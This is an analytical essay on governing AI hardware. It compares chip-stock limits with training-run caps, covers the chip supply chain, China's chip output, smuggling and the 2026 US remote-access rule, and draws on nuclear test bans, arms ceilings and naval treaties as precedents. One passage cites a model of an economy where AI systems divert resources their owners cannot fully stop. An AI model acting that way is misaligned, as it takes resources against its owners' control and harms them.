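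Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objects that Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents". He says that using a ceiling to spread AI is like using rent control to increase the supply of housing. The AI Futures Project replies that tradable permits are about the most market-based way to regulate hardware. Permits let buyers decide which uses are worth the price, but they don't add chips, so Krier's comparison still applies to the total supply.

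In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* and guessed that its chip rules would raise prices by "a few percent". He compared them with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14. He added that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 per cent a year, which would soon outweigh the increase.

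The estimate of a few per cent is plausible for the cost of registration and inspections, but it cannot include the cost of permits. If permits became the main constraint on hardware, as the plan predicts, buyers would pay much more than the cost of the paperwork. The estimate also assumes the rapid growth in compute that Forethought criticises, so it is almost no help in working out the cost of a fixed stock of chips.

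### Graphics cards and other consumer hardware

Plan A and the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave ordinary phones, laptops and gaming computers alone. Alexander notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so any cheaper device does not contain one. Price is only a rough guide to what a treaty might cover, because the fastest consumer graphics cards are probably less than ten times slower than an H100. The rule by Scher and colleagues protects individual buyers better than a price limit would, because it depends on the size of a group of chips, and even a card as fast as an H100 would be far below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

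A limit on AI chip production might make graphics cards cheaper, since factories could use some of the freed capacity for other products. If the limit also covered powerful graphics cards, those cards would become more expensive instead, and people who buy them for games or film editing would have to bid against AI companies for permits.

Consumer devices could become a problem if there were many more of them. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers, which no government could link together in secret. If production were heading towards twice its current level, which it would reach in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, the plan would consider tradable permits for consumer devices, or chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. Redesigned chips would not need a limit on numbers, and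 most buyers would lose little, but hobbyists and students would no longer be able to train models at home. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of devices needed to train a frontier model, so the problem would arise sooner.

### What shortages in 2026 show

No treaty limits chips, but the market in 2026 gives some idea of how buyers behave when supply is tight. The largest technology companies have kept raising their capital spending, and Nvidia's revenue has kept growing, although AI chips are very expensive. This suggests that buyers would want more chips than a quota allowed. However, their spending now pays for more chips and data centres, whereas a quota would stop supply from growing to meet demand.

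The shortage of memory chips is a closer parallel. AI servers compete for memory with phones and personal computers, which can raise the price of these devices even for people who never use AI. But high prices also encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and the shortage should ease when these open. Under a permanent quota, prices could stay high for as long as demand kept growing.

Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Such a pause delays new sites in one place, but existing chips keep running and companies can try to build elsewhere. It is therefore closer to a local restriction on facilities than to a limit on the world's stock of chips. None of these cases tests a training cap, because developers could still use their compute for runs of any size.

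### The case against slowing the spread of AI

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that policy should target only the development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, or ideally speed it up. They cite broad bans on new data centres as an example of badly reasoned policy that a political backlash might produce. If governments had to slow development, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models, though they are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

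A low limit on the stock of AI chips clearly fails their test. A training cap does better because it doesn't restrict inference, but it also wouldn't restrict most of the automated research that worries them. Their approach is closer to Lifland's limit on research compute and would be as hard to audit. A stock limit harms more people partly because it requires less inspection.

In response to the concern about slower diffusion, the AI Futures Project argues that AI systems as capable as the best human experts would spread quickly enough without further progress. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A, which lets hardware grow. The argument would not apply to a country that had the models but too few chips to run them.

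A modest limit on AI capacity could, however, raise welfare. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which owners cannot fully prevent AI systems from diverting resources, and each owner ignores part of the harm to others. In one example, welfare is highest when AI capacity is about 14 per cent below the level that competition produces, because lower installation costs and reduced risk together outweigh the lost production. Cuts beyond that point reduce welfare. In a version with two sectors, more capacity can raise welfare instead. The 14 per cent figure depends on chosen parameters, so it does not show where a treaty should set its limit.

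### What exemptions would cost

An agreement could reduce the burden by exempting science, medicine or all inference. A training cap already exempts inference, and it could also allow larger runs for particular purposes, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does for medical technology. Inspectors would then have to check that a model trained on, say, proteins or medical scans had not also learned to write software. They could not tell this from a power meter, so they would need to examine the training data and test the finished model. Inspectors could manage a few such projects, but if hundreds of companies described their models as medical, the exemption could undermine the cap.

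Exemptions from a stock limit are more dangerous, because the same chips that analyse scans can train a forbidden model. Suppose an agreement let each of 1,000 hospitals keep 100 H100s outside the count. Together they would have 100,000 uncounted chips, and each hospital could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor how the hospitals used their chips, which a stock limit otherwise makes unnecessary.

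Reserving part of the permitted stock for hospitals and universities would be safer, because the total number of chips would stay the same and they could remain in monitored data centres that these users reached over the internet. If these users paid less than the market price, some might resell their access, so the operator would still need to check who was using the chips. The reservation would also raise the price for everyone else.

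Exempting all inference from a stock limit would protect the most users but be the hardest exemption to enforce, because much of reinforcement learning looks like serving a model to users. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips will eventually allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. Until such mechanisms work, each exemption requires people to inspect the chips or trust the user.

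Governments would also have to decide who qualifies for exemptions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for leaving too much to later bargaining between powerful states, and points to the World Trade Organization's procedures for settling disputes as an alternative. Exemptions would need similar procedures, with published criteria and deadlines. Without them, a hospital's access to compute could depend on relations between the United States and China.

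## Dependence on a concentrated chip supply chain

Tracking new chips and withholding them from a country are practical only because so few companies can make them. China is trying to build a supply chain that needs no foreign companies, and its progress will affect how long hardware limits remain practical.

### From lithography machine to data centre

AI chips are made on silicon discs called wafers. A lithography machine projects patterns of light onto the wafer, and many rounds of projection and chemical treatment build up the circuits. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculations.

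The processor must then be packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, though Chinese companies have begun to produce some. TSMC also dominates the packaging method for leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative with comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work). Finally, server companies mount the chips in racks for data centres.

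Memory is the most expensive of these parts. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 63 per cent of component spending on chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in late 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Packaging accounted for 15 per cent and logic for about 13 to 14 per cent. But cost is a poor guide to how hard a part is to replace. Logic costs far less than memory, yet nobody could make the best processors without EUV machines.

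A production cap depends on this concentration, because inspectors could compare the records of the memory makers, the processor factory and the packaging plant. If a plant declared 100,000 chips but had received enough memory for 120,000, its operator would have to explain the difference. Epoch AI already makes a rough version of this comparison from outside by estimating how much of the world's logic, memory and packaging capacity the four designers use each quarter. A cap agreed only by the United States and China would still need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, where most of these companies are based.

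A stockpile limit requires records of chips leaving the factory to check that declarations are complete. A training cap also depends on the supply chain, but only indirectly, because workload checks miss chips that left the factory unrecorded.

### How long a rival would need

China has the best chance of building a second supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes this to the country's protected home market and vast production capacity, which let companies cut costs and pay for research.

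China can already make advanced processors in large numbers. In September 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processors a year, though they would be slower than TSMC's. The Council on Foreign Relations describes SMIC as stuck at "7 nanometres", an older generation of manufacturing, because the United States and its allies restrict exports of chip-making equipment.

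Memory is the tighter constraint for now. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum Group forecasts that China will become independent in memory in 2027 or 2028, citing the rapid growth of the Chinese memory company CXMT. But that growth is weak evidence about high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is much harder to make than ordinary memory. Epoch AI is more cautious, estimating that Huawei's output could remain at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, and that the memory shortage will ease as production grows through 2030.

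Lithography is harder to forecast. SMIC's difficulties suggest that China has no substitute for EUV machines in volume production, but they don't show when it might have one. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. Both judgements are reasonable given the present market, but neither includes an estimate of how long it will remain true.

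### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei says it expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Eric Xu, a Huawei executive, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but that the company cannot make enough even for Chinese customers (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, a Russian trade report). Huawei also says it plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026).

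Outside estimates put Huawei's total output far below that of its American competitors. The Hudson Institute cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, to argue for continued controls.

| Source of estimate | Huawei's computing capacity produced in 2026 | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Less than 4% | Nvidia |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 4%, on very generous assumptions | Nvidia |
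| Institute for Progress | 0.9% to 2.3% | All US production |

The Council on Foreign Relations assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even at that output, its share would fall to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, so Huawei may not be able to repeat that output. Huawei can lead the Chinese market despite producing so few chips because Nvidia now sells very little there.

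These percentages help show who is ahead, but an agreement depends on the absolute number of chips. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or very roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. If China could combine even the lower number of chips and run them at half their peak rate, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under three months. This would be difficult in practice because, as Epoch AI noted in 2025, Huawei's chips were spread among many developers and often defective. Still, China already makes enough chips to break the loosest proposed training cap without importing any more.

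### Smuggling and prosecutions

US export controls test limits on chips under harsh conditions, because China never agreed to them and does not admit American inspectors.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 of them, and the rest is Epoch AI's allowance for undetected smuggling. Even the documented part rests largely on accusations that have not yet been tested in court. The median is only about 3 per cent of a world stock of 20 million, but around a third of China's total, so an error in it would affect estimates of China's stock much more than estimates of the world's.

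ChinaTalk reports that the US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At $40,000 each, that would be nearly 190,000 chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other entities in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The case shows how much hardware can pass through a single intermediary before the authorities act, although an investigation does not prove that Megaspeed broke the law.

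Most of the known smuggling took place after the manufacturer had sold the chips, but checks at the factory can fail too. Until November 2026, chip manufacturers and packagers could clear some advanced chips for Chinese designers by self-certifying them, without a licence. Inspectors enforcing a production cap would need to check who was buying the chips as well as how many were made.

### The rule on rented compute

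A company can use chips without importing them. As controls tightened, Chinese demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes these data centres as renting out the compute that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover computing services. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the bureau's new position as a significant change of policy.

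The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The bureau issued the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Data centres that already provide such compute to these companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

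The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At half their peak 8-bit rate, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days but would need more than 40 years to reach 10²⁷. The rule would be far too loose to enforce the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but it is strict relative to the higher caps.

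The rule mostly limits access to hardware, so officials can apply it without knowing what each customer computes, with two exceptions. First, several data centres count together if they share computing resources or workloads, and officials may need to examine the work to find out whether they do. Second, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, so officials would have to check that chips rented for recommendations were not training language models. ChinaTalk warns that a broad reading of this exemption could seriously weaken the rule. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one short-video company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

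Analysts can only model the rule's effect on China. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, although in April it had put the share above a third. Counting only clusters large enough for frontier training, it estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimated a similar overall share in October. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented abroad. Its forecast for the end of 2027, made before the rule, was 8.8 million, including 2.8 million rented abroad.

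In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping all of it might gain the United States about a year. The actual delay depends heavily on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain because President Trump has successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate the company's co-founder, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down amid a scandal over diverted chips. A Chinese company could also rent chips inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects officials to address this.

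The concentrated supply chain gives the authorities a few places to act. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi after the rule appeared. Because there are so few manufacturers, an American rule could quickly affect Chinese designers and factories in Asia, including some whose products were not AI chips for data centres.

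The rule may also produce better data for a future stockpile limit, because exporters are expected to keep records of who uses the chips they sell. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk argued in April that without customer checks the US government could not know how much compute China had or how China used it.

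### Controls as leverage or as a spur to independence

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries. Chip controls are an obvious way to do this, but they give China a reason to agree only if the United States is willing to relax them in return.

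This argument also affects which limit a treaty could use. A freeze on chip stocks would preserve the American lead in hardware, so by this reasoning China would probably refuse it. An equal ceiling on chip stocks would require the United States to give up most of its chips. A cap on individual training runs would set the same maximum for both countries, although the one with more chips could still run more models and experiments.

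Critics reply that controls destroy the dependence they rely on. The Cipher Brief argues that they have encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own technology and a separate supply of chips. The Asia Society adds that China has retaliated by restricting rare earths and other critical minerals, so each side can now threaten the other's industry. Nvidia's Huang has made a commercial version of the argument, saying that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American compute.

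The Institute for Progress disputes this. It expects Beijing to favour domestic chips through procurement rules whatever the United States does, so American exports would add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese production.

Nvidia's sales give each side some support. According to ServerNews, Beijing began pushing companies towards domestic chips after Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusing licences for the faster H200 with case-by-case review. Yet the first H200 shipments brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The ban probably sped up China's move to domestic chips, but lifting it did not reverse that move.

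By 2026, China had strong reasons to replace foreign chips, but it still lacked memory chips and the equipment to make faster processors. Controls on chip-making equipment therefore probably delay a second supply chain more than controls on finished chips do. Allowing some chip sales while restricting equipment might preserve more leverage, but it would also leave China with more chips to use if negotiations failed.

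Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis shows that the American lead in compute depends heavily on how controls affect Chinese chip production. It models a "transactional" policy, in which Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud providers, and a strict policy that stops smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdraws H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger installed American compute would be than all the compute available to Chinese companies.

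| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese production | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave the United States with a larger lead. But if strict controls led to strong growth and the transactional policy led to weak growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold in both cases, and under strict controls much more of China's compute would come from factories that other countries could not influence. The model does not establish whether controls speed up Chinese production. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a mixture of the two policies, with Beijing continuing to pursue self-reliance.

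The evidence so far favours using controls as leverage soon. If the forecasts for memory are right, HBM will become much less useful as leverage between 2027 and 2030, while EUV machines may remain useful for longer. American bargaining power is also weaker than the hardware gap suggests. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, yet puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind, partly because of distillation.

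### If a second full supply chain existed

A second full supply chain would have its own lithography machines, processor factories, memory and packaging. Its effect on an agreement would depend on whether the country that controlled that supply chain took part.

| Limit | The country takes part | The country stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Production cap | Inspectors must monitor both chains | World production has no ceiling |
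| Stockpile limit | Each count depends on records from both chains | The outsider's stock can grow, and it can secretly supply parties |
| Facility limit | Known sites remain limited; undeclared factories can supply hidden ones | The outsider can build sites of any size |
| Training cap | Workload checks continue at known sites | Parties remain bound, but the outsider can train larger models |

If China built a complete chip supply chain of its own, foreign governments would lose much of their power to punish it for violating a production cap. If China expelled inspectors today, those governments could withhold EUV machines, memory and TSMC's services, and China would struggle to expand production. With its own supply chain, it could keep adding chips, and breakout times that assume no new supply would no longer apply. Doubling the number of factories would not by itself defeat a cap, since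 chip factories are large and fairly easy to find.

A stockpile limit would weaken less visibly. Inspectors could still count every declared chip correctly, but they could no longer use the sales records of a few foreign companies to check whether the declaration was complete. If one factory's records were false, the gap between the declared and actual stock would grow each month. Inspectors would have to keep searching for hidden chips indefinitely, although tracking was supposed to make a single initial search enough.

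At known data centres, a training cap would depend less than a chip limit on a concentrated supply chain, because power measurements and repeated computations work the same way whoever made the chips. Some other methods would need adapting, since Huawei's chips would not contain a meter designed into Nvidia's. But the cap would cover a shrinking share of the world's compute if unrecorded chips kept entering use.

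Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips. This would be easiest while ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. Once another company made them, inspectors would need access to that company too, preferably before it equipped any factories the inspectors did not know about.

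## Nuclear test bans, arsenal ceilings and naval limits as precedents

No government has yet had to choose between limiting AI chips and limiting training runs, but arms-control negotiators have faced similar choices for a century. A nuclear test ban restricts an activity that states use to improve their weapons, much as a training cap restricts the runs that produce better AI models. A ceiling on missiles, warheads or warships restricts what a state holds, as a limit on AI chips would. Under most of these agreements, states put more effort into whatever the text did not restrict.

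### Three inspections a year or seven

Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1955, a year after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific turned out almost twice as powerful as predicted and its fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* describes verification as the most persistent obstacle. Underground tests were the hardest to verify because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. In 1958 experts from eight countries proposed a network of more than 170 control posts, but agreed that inspectors would still have to visit some sites. American tests then showed that the proposed methods of telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than the experts had believed.

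According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. Moscow withdrew the offer in 1961, complaining of "NATO spies", and later revived it. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes a misunderstanding that made the bargaining harder. The American negotiator Arthur Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten inspections in an informal conversation without an interpreter, but the Soviet side believed he had offered two to four.

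The two sides also disagreed about how much ground each team could search, who could serve as an inspector, and what would justify a visit. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but also stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Negotiators then left out underground tests and finished a treaty in ten days. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides trusted their existing means of detection. The ban includes peaceful explosions because telling them apart from weapons tests would have required additional controls.

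The treaty reduced fallout but did not stop weapons development. American officials began preparing more powerful underground tests in August 1963, the month it was signed. The United States conducted most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after the treaty. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, concludes that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

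If negotiators took the same approach to AI, they would cap training in large, declared data centres and exempt whatever inspectors could not see. Developers would then have a reason to move their work to small or scattered sites. Underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 treaty allowed, at least cost more than the tests it banned. Training across many sites is also less efficient than training in one place, but that penalty may shrink as methods improve.

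### The 150-kiloton threshold

The closest nuclear equivalent of a training cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) between the United States and the Soviet Union. It prohibits underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The parties also promised to keep the number of tests "to a minimum" but set no figure.

One of the negotiators recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegations left the yield limit to their leaders, and that he expected it to be between 100 and 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits. Van der Vink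 and Paine think the limit was set at 150 mainly because that interfered least with American weapons programmes.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, but its limit on the power of underground tests did not apply until 31 March 1976. Until then both countries were free to test new warheads, and the American ones were two to seven times as powerful as the treaty would allow. The results let the United States certify warheads for its next generation of missiles. A training cap with an announced starting date would create the same incentive to rush, and developers would keep the weights of every model they finished before that date.

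The threshold ended the largest tests, but during the next 14 years the United States conducted about 220 more underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

### Measuring an explosion from another country

Any test near 150 kilotons was easy to detect, but its yield was harder to measure. Seismologists estimated it with a formula of this form:

**seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for geology**

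Seismologists had derived A and B, the constants in their formula for estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic waves, mostly from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs part of the waves. Explosions in the colder rock of Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested, therefore looked larger than they were. When seismologists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965, they got an estimate of 300 kilotons.

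In 1977 an American scientific panel accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the yields. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the inadequate correction, since the best estimates were consistent with compliance. Critics of the treaty treated the violations as established at the time. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that they showed the danger of signing agreements without "ironclad" verification.

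Officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test therefore had only a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, though some officials told Congress that the uncertainty would let the Soviet Union test at 300 kilotons unnoticed. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would have looked legal about one time in five, and three such tests in a row about one time in a hundred.

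The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor of two because they expected to detect any sustained programme of illegal tests and thought that one or two undetected tests would bring little military advantage. This reasoning is much weaker for AI. A weapons programme needs a series of tests, but a state might need only one successful training run above the cap and could then use the resulting model indefinitely.

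President Reagan wanted measurements at the test site. In the American method, called CORRTEX, technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. They estimated the yield from how fast the cable was crushed. At a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation by the United States. Soviet seismologists estimated the yield at 140 kilotons, using the distant measurements that American officials had dismissed.

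The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. Its new verification protocol let each side take on-site measurements of the other's tests if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and inspect the test site if it was above 35. Inspections began well below the legal limit, and some AI drafts similarly set a monitoring threshold below the ban.

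The protocol also counts explosions as a single test, and adds up their yields, if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres wide. A similar rule would not work for training runs, because the rounds of training that improve one model can be months and many kilometres apart.

### A ban on all tests and what replaced them

In 1996 negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. It can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. The online encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists nine that have not, including the United States, Russia, China and India. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

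The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already works. More than 300 of its 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready to record seismic waves, sounds in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, whose yield was probably below one kiloton. On-site inspections, the most intrusive part of the system, cannot begin until the treaty is in force, which still depends on politics.

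The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. Its laboratories simulate explosions on supercomputers, study the physics with powerful lasers, and compress plutonium in experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They have refurbished several older warheads this way and are working on a newer one, the W93, which they plan to certify without a nuclear test.

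A training cap would leave developers with similar substitutes, such as small experiments and the study of existing models. Past work gives an advantage under both a test ban and a training cap. American weapons designers can check their simulations against data from about 1,000 tests, which a new nuclear power lacks. Companies that had trained large models before a cap would know which methods worked at that scale, while newcomers would have to guess.

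### Ceilings on launchers and warheads

In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could be used to count the launchers, which were silos in the ground or tubes on submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. The United States had already begun to fit missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets.

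The agreement allowed 1,054 American silos. At one warhead per missile, they would have held 1,054 warheads, but the United States put three on each of 550 missiles, which raised the total to 2,154. It also put about ten warheads on each of 496 submarine missiles. The Soviet Union followed, with up to ten on each of its 308 largest missiles. A limit on the number of AI chips would similarly allow total computing power to grow, because owners could replace old chips with faster ones.

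| Agreement | In force | Main limits | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet missile launchers | Satellites and other national intelligence |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Data exchanges, inspections, American monitors at a Russian missile factory |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Data exchanges, up to 18 inspections a year |

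Negotiators responded to the growth in warheads by changing what they counted. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, counted every missile as having multiple warheads if its type had been tested with them. START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. These rules counted what a weapon could carry, so nobody had to look inside each one. Measuring chips in H100-equivalents is similar, because it rates each type of chip by its computing performance.

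New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host opened its nose section and showed them the warheads under covers, so they could count the objects without seeing their design. But each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and warheads in storage did not count. The United States declared a stockpile of 3,748 warheads in September 2023, more than twice the number the treaty allowed it to deploy.

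Either country could therefore have exceeded the ceiling by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids this weakness by also counting stored chips.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Unlike the test bans, which required no reductions, the agreements on arsenal ceilings reduced arsenals while they lasted. However, the largest reductions came around the end of the Cold War, when both governments already wanted fewer weapons, so the ceilings do not account for all of the reductions.

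### Battleships, cruisers and the 35,000-ton limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each ship and each country's total tonnage. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also halted almost all battleship construction for ten years.

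For cruisers, which are smaller and faster, the treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on the total. The navies responded by building many cruisers close to the maximum. A training cap without a limit on the stock of chips would likewise restrict the size of each project but not the number of projects.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added ceilings on the British, American and Japanese cruiser fleets, with separate limits for heavy cruisers and for light cruisers, which had smaller guns. Japan then built the Mogami class as light cruisers but designed them to take eight-inch guns, which it installed after the limits had lapsed. Inspectors checking a limit on stocks of AI chips would face a comparable problem if owners could quickly upgrade a permitted chip or connect it to others.

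Each government had to report the displacement of its new ships (their weight, as the treaty defined it), but the others had no right to check. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons, which the British discovered in 1936 when one of the cruisers came to Gibraltar for repairs. Italy also declared its new battleship Littorio at 35,000 tons, although it displaced more than 40,000. While the treaty was in force, governments cheated on weight, which outsiders could not easily measure, but none hid an entire battleship.

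Japan resented being limited to 60 per cent of the British or American total. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Eleven months later Japan began building Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, which entered service in December 1941. Japan's rivals therefore had seven years between the notice and the first ship far above the old limit. A state with a million chips could break out of a training cap in about ten weeks, by the rough calculation made earlier for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

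### Where the comparison breaks down

The main difference between a nuclear test and a training run is that other countries can detect the test. An explosion sends waves through the ground that instruments thousands of kilometres away can record, whether or not the tester cooperates. The only comparable signs of a training run outside the building are heat and electricity use, which ordinary data centres also show. The parties to a training cap would therefore need access to each other's data centres from the first day, whereas the parties to the 1963 treaty could rely on their own detectors. Large data centres are easier to see from orbit, so the parties to a limit on chip stocks could use satellites much as SALT's parties did, although they would still have to count the chips inside.

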